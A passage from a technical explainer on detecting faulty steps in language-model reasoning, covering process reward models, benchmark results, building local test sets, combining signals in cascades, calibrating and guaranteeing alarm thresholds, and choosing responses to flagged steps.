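The rest of the drop comes largely from errors that the PRMs don't recognise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared the four best PRMs with four strong general models, with thinking mode off, on the flawed solutions:

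| Result on flawed solutions | PRMs | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a sound step before the first error | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| Missed the first error | 52.7% | 26.6% |
| Found the first error | 24.6% | 44.8% |

The PRMs missed 67.2% of knowledge errors, while the general models missed 28.9%. S3 is a knowledge error, so the explicit rule about colliding bodies is likely to be a more dependable check than a mathematics PRM. The general models more often flagged a step too early. GPT-5.5 flagged a sound step before the first error in 41.7% of flawed solutions.

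Training on other subjects helps only a little. The PRM that Pisano and Navigli trained with planning data scored 28.8, about two points above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. VersaPRM, whose training data covers 14 subjects, reached 34.1. But that data also comes from MMLU-Pro, so VersaPRM may have seen some of the science questions in LSR-Ben. It still did worse than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in physics and chemistry.

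### The case against scoring steps

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that step scoring is often the wrong approach outside mathematics. They trained four kinds of evaluator from the same underlying models. Two judge the whole solution and two judge its steps. Within each pair, one gives only a score and the other writes a critique before scoring.

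In mathematics, with human step labels from PRM800K, their results favoured step scoring among the evaluators that give only a score. But on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the step scorer did no better than the whole-solution scorer, the step-by-step critic did worst, and the whole-solution critic did best. The whole-solution critic also did best on graduate-level science questions, and it did at least as well as the step-by-step critic on medical and legal examinations.

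Expert labels cost too much, so the step labels for these subjects came from Llama-3.1-70B, which makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K and found that the step scorer was highly sensitive to the noise.

Errors also accumulate with length. Suppose that a solution's score is the product of its $T$ step scores, so that the error in its logarithm is the sum of the step errors $\varepsilon_t$. If these errors are independent, average zero and have variance $v$, then

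$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\right)^{2}\right] = Tv .$$

The expected squared error is then four times as large for forty steps as for ten. Lee and colleagues prove, under weaker assumptions, that the error grows at least in proportion to $T$. For an evaluator of whole solutions, they prove a limit on the error that doesn't depend on length. In their measurements, both step evaluators lost considerably more accuracy on long solutions than the other two evaluators did.

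The third reason is that the step-by-step critic was trained on too few long solutions. A large model wrote critiques for the training data, and the program kept only those whose verdicts matched the step labels. Long solutions give more chances for a mismatch, so most of the discarded critiques were of long solutions. This filtering left 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the whole-solution critic.

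Lee and colleagues add that training on first-error labels leads step evaluators to reject a solution that contains a mistake but later corrects it and reaches the right answer.

This is a strong case against using step scores to choose among solutions. It doesn't settle whether an evaluator can find defective steps, because Lee and colleagues graded every evaluator by whether it accepted or selected solutions with the right final answer. By that measure, a critic of whole solutions that accepted the carts path would receive a perfect score while giving the user no information about S1 or S3.

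Their test of recoveries shows the difference. It uses the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step, which make up 15.3% of that set. A solution counts even if the generator never noticed its mistake, so the carts path would qualify. Step evaluators did poorly on these solutions because they rejected them, but rejecting them is usually correct for a step monitor.

The test therefore provides little evidence about true self-correction. Hard2Verify doesn't provide much either, because its solutions are finished, exam-style proofs without the false starts of a long thinking process. These comparisons barely test how well small evaluators handle retracted steps.

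Two of the objections, that labels are noisy and that errors accumulate with length, still apply to a step monitor. The LSR-Ben results are a more serious problem for small PRMs, because they do badly there on the task a step monitor performs.

Score-only evaluators need less computation. In Lee and colleagues' tests, they took 0.0005 seconds per solution, while the whole-solution critic, which wrote ten critiques per solution, took 0.057 seconds. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend a score-only PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and the time limit is tight.

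### Building a local test set

Public scores can narrow the choice of evaluator, but its error rates depend on the subject, the generator and the definition of a defect. A team can measure them with its own test set:

1. Collect paths from the generator in actual use, on the questions that users ask, and keep the long ones. Sample at random. If the team labels only steps that the evaluator flagged, it can never count the misses.
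2. Include enough paths with right final answers to score them separately.
3. Have two people label every step with the same questions as in the labelling guide for the carts, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and settle disagreements with a third.
4. Plant extra errors of the types that rarely occur naturally, and keep each original path as a control. A second person should confirm that each planted step really is defective.
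5. Report recall separately for invalid inferences, broken domain rules, wrong calculations and missing premises. Report planted and natural errors separately too, because an evaluator may find artificial mistakes easier.
6. Choose any threshold on different paths from the ones used for the final test.

Collecting natural errors takes a lot of labelling time. If one step in twenty is defective, finding 100 defects requires labelling about 2,000 steps. Annotators for LSR-Ben took about ten minutes per solution to find the first error. At that rate, 2,000 steps would take each annotator roughly 24 hours. Labelling the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step.

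Each result needs an interval to show how much it could vary by chance. If the evaluator catches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ defective steps, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Defective steps caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
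| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65–74% |

A hundred defects are enough to tell a useful evaluator from a poor one. If the team divides them among five classes, the result for each class is very rough, so the team should plant more defects in the classes that matter most. The measured false-alarm rate is also imprecise. An evaluator that raises no false alarms on 300 sound steps could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%.

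The formula treats steps as independent, but steps from one path share a topic and a style, so an evaluator may fail on several of them together. Resampling whole paths is safer. A program draws as many paths as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates recall. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

To compare two evaluators, run both on the same steps and look at the cases where they differ. Suppose the first catches 77 of 100 defects and the second catches 70, with 12 caught only by the first and 5 only by the second. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the test set is too small to show which is better.

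## Combining the signals and setting the alarm threshold

An evaluator with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2% sounds accurate, but most of its flags can still be wrong. Its results on 1,000 steps depend on how many of them are defective:

| Defective steps | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (16%) | 112 | 17 | 87% |
| 50 (5%) | 35 | 19 | 65% |
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 20 | 26% |
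| 5 (0.5%) | 3 or 4 | 20 | 15% |

The share of defective steps in real datasets covers this whole range. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 0.5% of steps for true/false expressions, 3.4% for arithmetic, 7.3% for GSM8K and 15.9% for PRMBench, which contains planted errors. Estimates also vary for a single dataset. For PRM800K, the same paper reports 4.2% in its sample, while figures from Murugaboopathy and colleagues imply 8.7% and those from Agrawal and colleagues 26.9%. Differences in sampling and in the treatment of "neutral" steps probably explain most of the gap. A team therefore has to estimate the share from its own labelled paths.

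### False alarms over a whole path

A long path gives an evaluator many chances to raise a false alarm. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate $f$ per sound step, the chance that a sound path of $T$ steps gets at least one flag is

$$1-(1-f)^T .$$

If each step in a correct 20-step path has an independent 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, the path has a 33% chance of triggering at least one. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per step, or about 0.10% for a 50-step path.

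False alarms tend to cluster in certain paths. The share of sound paths with a flag equals the average number of false flags per sound path divided by the average number in a flagged one. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a sound 20-step path gets 0.4 false flags on average. If flagged paths have four each, 10% of sound paths get a flag. The share can range from 2%, if every step in a flagged path is flagged, to 40%, if no path gets more than one flag. Counting flagged paths in a labelled sample is more reliable than calculating their share from the step rate.

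### Any signal, a weighted score or a cascade

The simplest way to combine signals is to flag a step if any check flags it. This suits checks that catch different defects, since a logic check can catch S1 and a physics rule can catch S3. But the false alarms also add up. Three checks with independent false-alarm rates of 2% would together flag 5.9% of sound steps and 70% of sound 20-step paths. Only checks that are almost never wrong, such as Gull and colleagues' arithmetic check, should be able to raise an alarm alone. Requiring two checks to agree would reduce false alarms but could miss both S1 and S3.

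A weighted score lets weaker signals contribute without triggering an alarm on their own. Logistic regression can produce this score. It uses the same formula as the simplest probe, but its inputs are signals such as a PRM score and the peak entropy instead of the hidden state. Developers fit the weights on labelled steps. Cheung and colleagues fitted such a score using the output of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, token probabilities, summaries of hidden states, and surface features such as length and position as inputs.

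| Dataset | AUROC without PRM | AUROC, PRM alone | AUROC, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.856 | 0.942 | 0.970 |
| GSM8K | 0.750 | 0.866 | 0.881 |
| ProcessBench | 0.706 | 0.880 | 0.894 |
| PRMBench | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.834 |

The combined score beat the PRM on all four, though usually by little. A better AUROC also doesn't guarantee a better alarm. On GSM8K, Cheung and colleagues set the threshold for each score so that at most 5% of paths would contain an error before the first flag. With the PRM alone, 82% of the text came before the first flag, compared with only 63% for the combined score. One high score on an early sound step is enough to cause a premature flag, but it barely affects the AUROC.

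Fitted weights can also reflect quirks of the labels. On PRM800K, surface features alone reached an AUROC of 0.992, probably because many labelled solutions stop at the first error, so being last suggests a step is wrong whatever it contains. A monitor should leave out features such as the distance from the end of the path, which isn't available while the generator is still writing.

The score also has to distinguish failed checks from checks that didn't apply. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system built for training rewards. The system leaves steps with no applicable check out of the average and counts a check with missing evidence as failed. A monitor could have a separate input for "not covered", so that S2 doesn't lose points because no physics rule covers it.

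In a cascade, cheap checks decide which steps go to a solver, a large model or a person. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that the best policy has two thresholds if the cheap score is a reliable probability. In terms of a defect probability $q$, passing a step costs $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average, flagging it costs $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and the expensive check costs $C_{\text{check}}$. The expensive check is the best choice when

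$$\frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} < q < 1-\frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{false}}} .$$

If the loss is 50 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a check, the monitor should pass steps whose probability of being defective is below 0.02, flag those above 0.80 and check the rest. If the losses are such that the lower threshold exceeds the upper one, no step is worth checking.

The lightweight evaluator's score must also be sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. If 5% of steps are defective, a score of 0.05 for every step is perfectly calibrated, but at the alarm threshold used here, every step would go to the more thorough check.

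Kiyani and colleagues assume that the stronger check is always right, but solvers and large models make mistakes. Suppose the lightweight evaluator forwards 80% of defective steps and 10% of sound ones, and the stronger check flags 85% of the forwarded defective steps and 5% of the forwarded sound ones. If 5% of steps are defective, 1,000 steps require 135 stronger checks, which produce 34 true flags and about 5 false ones. Recall is 68% and precision is 88%. Even a perfect stronger check couldn't raise recall above 80%, because it only sees the defective steps that the lightweight evaluator forwards. If both stages tend to accept the same fluent errors, the result will be worse.

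*ConfSpec* (2026), a method for faster reasoning, uses a similar cascade. A small model drafts a step and judges whether it matches a large model's version. The large model takes over the judgement only when the small model's confidence is below a threshold, so the small model's confident mistakes go uncorrected.

Using a score to select which steps to check works better than checking at regular intervals. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested when to check the actions of coding agents. Checks in the closing phase covered 4% of steps, and the agents solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the original cost. Checks on every fifth step covered 21% of steps, about five times as many, and the agents solved slightly fewer tasks (75.0%).

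### The carts in a cascade

The table uses the thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80 from the cost example. The combined scores are invented.

| Step | Arithmetic and physics rules | Score | Expensive check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Not covered | 0.30 | Solver | Flag: invalid inference |
| S2 | Not covered | 0.01 | None | Pass |
| S3 | Conflicts with the collision rule | 0.01 | None | Flag: domain rule |
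| S4 | Calculation correct | 0.06 | Large model | Pass |
| S5 | Agrees with the collision rule | 0.01 | None | Pass |
| S6 | Agrees with the collision rule | 0.01 | None | Pass |

S3 has a low score because the generator wrote it fluently and the PRM accepted it. The monitor catches it only because a conflict with a trusted rule raises an alarm directly. If the conflict were another input to the weighted score, the other signals could outweigh it.

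S1 goes to the solver, which finds that the cited premises don't entail the conclusion. S4 goes to a large model because uncertainty over the word "Therefore" raised the step's score, and the large model finds no defect. Two of the six steps needed a compute-intensive check. If S1 had scored 0.01, it would have passed without one, however accurate the solver was.

### Calibration and guaranteed thresholds

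A score is calibrated if it matches the defect rate among steps with that score, so that about 20% of steps scored 0.2 are defective. Two common ways to calibrate a score are temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by the same factor, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed defect rates.

Calibration helps predict precision, but it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. It doesn't determine how many sound steps score above 0.2, or how often a long sound path contains at least one such step. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which uses calibrated scores to decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, also distinguishes good average calibration from a bound on errors.

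Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate per path. Adapted to a step monitor, the basic procedure is:

1. Collect paths in which experts judged every step sound.
2. Score the steps and record the highest defect score in each path.
3. Sort these maximums and take one near the top as the threshold. A binomial formula gives its rank.

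For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence and 200 sound paths, the threshold is the 196th-lowest value, which only four paths exceed. With 59 paths, the threshold is the highest value, and with fewer, no threshold can guarantee the limit at that confidence. A limit of 1% requires at least 299 paths. The steps in a path can depend on each other in any way, because the procedure uses only one number per path.

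Sadhuka and colleagues themselves calibrate on paths with the right final answer, which would make any flag on the carts path a false alarm.

A threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms can still have low recall. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with the limit set at 40%, this threshold on the raw scores kept false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failing paths. Sadhuka and colleagues' full method replaces the latest score with an estimate of how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in a failing path than in a successful one. It caught 78% of failing paths with a false-alarm rate of 31%. Its drawback for a step monitor is that the alarm depends on accumulated evidence, so the step that triggers it may not be the defective one.

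Cheung and colleagues control misses instead. Their method, CROP, keeps the text before the first flag and limits how often that text contains an error. From $n$ labelled paths, it takes the most lenient threshold for which

$$\frac{1+\text{paths with an error in the kept text}}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 199 paths and $\alpha = 5\%$, at most nine can have such an error. How much text is kept depends on the evaluator and the material. At 5%, CROP kept an average of 97% of each path on arithmetic, 47% on ProcessBench and 22% on PRMBench.

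The 5% limit is a share of all paths, not a miss rate on flawed paths. Most paths in the arithmetic and GSM8K data were sound. Among the flawed paths in that data, the kept text included an error in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on where the first error was.

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that new paths come from the same source as the calibration paths. When Cheung and colleagues fitted and calibrated a score on arithmetic and applied it to GSM8K, the risk was 14.8% instead of 5%. When they fitted and calibrated on GSM8K and applied the score to arithmetic, the risk was 5.1%, but only by luck. The guarantee can also hold on average but fail for a subgroup, such as paths of ten or more steps, which had a risk of 9.7%. A team with enough short and long paths can calibrate separately for each. It should also recalibrate after any change to the generator, the evaluator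 or the kind of question.

Kiyani and colleagues offer an algorithm that doesn't assume exchangeability and adjusts both thresholds each time the stronger check returns a verdict. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to that check, since otherwise it would get no information about confident mistakes. Its error limits hold for the steps that actually arrive, apart from a margin that matters most early on, with the stronger check's verdicts taken as correct.

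### The Reasoning Safety Monitor

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a working system that checks steps while the generator writes. They call it the Reasoning Safety Monitor. It looks for nine types of error:

- **Reading the question:** misinterpretation, missing constraints, and wrong translation into symbols.
- **Reasoning:** logical fallacies, calculation errors and inconsistency.
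- **Managing the process:** loops, drifting from the goal, and premature conclusions.

S1 is a logical fallacy under this scheme, which lists affirming the consequent as an example of that type. S3 does not clearly fit any of the types, because none covers a false rule of the field.

Wang and colleagues had people label 4,155 reasoning chains with these types. Of the chains, 1,044 came from ProcessBench and the rest from deliberately manipulated models. Nearly all the natural errors from Omni-MATH were reading or reasoning errors, and at most 1.7% were process errors.

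The monitor treats each double line break as the end of a step. It sends the question, all the steps so far and the list of error types to a general language model. The prompt limits the verdict to the latest step and exempts guesses such as "Maybe X is true". The model returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty text and an explanation. If it reports an error, the monitor stops the generator.

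They tested it on 450 chains with an error, apparently 50 of each type, and counted how often it named the first wrong step.

| Evaluator | All nine types | Six types of reading and reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with Gemini-3-Flash | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Monitor with gpt-oss-20b | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash without the list of types | 63.1% | 82.0% |

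The last column averages the published results for the six types that matter most to a step monitor. Listing the error types improved Gemini's accuracy on these six by just over one point. Almost all of the 24-point overall gain came from process errors, especially loops, where accuracy rose from 2% to 94%. Missing constraints were the hardest type, with 42% accuracy.

With Gemini-3-Flash, the monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 clean chains (1.04%), compared with seven for the PRM. Two cases are too few for a precise rate, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.7%. The chains were probably easy, since the grade-school part of ProcessBench has exactly 193 error-free solutions. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for gpt-oss-20b.

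The monitor adds little delay because it checks one step while the generator writes the next. If writing a step takes two seconds and checking it takes one, the user waits one extra second at the end. Wang and colleagues measured delay only on manipulated models. In one test, the response took 4% longer than a normal one. In an unfavourable case, the generator looped without double line breaks, so the monitor received the whole output as one step, and the total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds.

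The monitor isn't lightweight, despite its short delay. It needs no training, but a 20-step path requires 20 calls to a general model, each with a written verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this uses a lot of computation and suggest training a smaller model to do the same job. Until such a model is available, the monitor fits better as the second stage of a cascade, where it checks only the steps forwarded by a lighter first stage. If the first stage forwards 13.5% of steps, a 20-step path would need about three calls instead of 20.

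### Responding to a flag

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a defective step and $C$ the cost of acting on a sound one. Acting pays if $qB > (1-q)C$, or

$$q > \frac{C}{B+C} .$$

The costs below are invented, but the order is typical of low-stakes use:

| Response | $B$ | $C$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the step | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
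| Ask for a recheck | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Send it to a person | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Stop the generator | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

One monitor can use all four thresholds at once. Logging adds almost no overhead, and if the log also includes a random sample of unflagged steps, the team can later use it to estimate how many defective steps the monitor missed.

Rechecking uses extra tokens and can lower accuracy. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, had Qwen3-4B test its own answers and change them only if the tests failed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, rechecking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On MATH-500, rechecking raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%, but many of the original failures were answers cut off by the token limit. Doubling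 that limit without rechecking gave 76.0% and used far fewer tokens.

Rechecking only the attempts likely to benefit worked slightly better on MATH-500, with 76.3% accuracy, and reduced the share of correct answers made wrong from 2.2% to 1.0%. A simple classifier that used features such as length and whether the answer was complete chose those attempts almost as well as a trained 1.7-billion-parameter model. Dip and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether a recheck would repair S3. A cautious monitor would recheck only the flagged step and keep the original text until another check confirms the change.

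After stopping the generator, a program can discard everything from the flagged step onwards and have a model continue from there. Cheung and colleagues tried this with four models on two datasets, and it beat the best alternative in five of the eight combinations. On flawed paths, if the kept text ended before or at the first error, accuracy was about six points higher than when the model started again from the question. If the kept text included an error, accuracy was 20 points lower. An early flag is much safer than a late one for restarts, which favours a lower threshold than one chosen by considering only the harm from stopping.

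Human reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. In the example with 5% defective steps, 1,000 steps produce 54 flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes nine hours, more than three of which are spent on sound steps. If reviewers have only three hours, the threshold has to rise until about 18 flags remain, even if the formula gives a lower threshold.

In high-stakes work, a missed error may do so much harm that the threshold for human review falls close to zero. *Grading the Graders* (2026) recommends formal checks there whenever the property being checked can be written as a rule. Otherwise, it recommends human review and a clear label of the remaining risk. A low-stakes draft may need only the model's own check.
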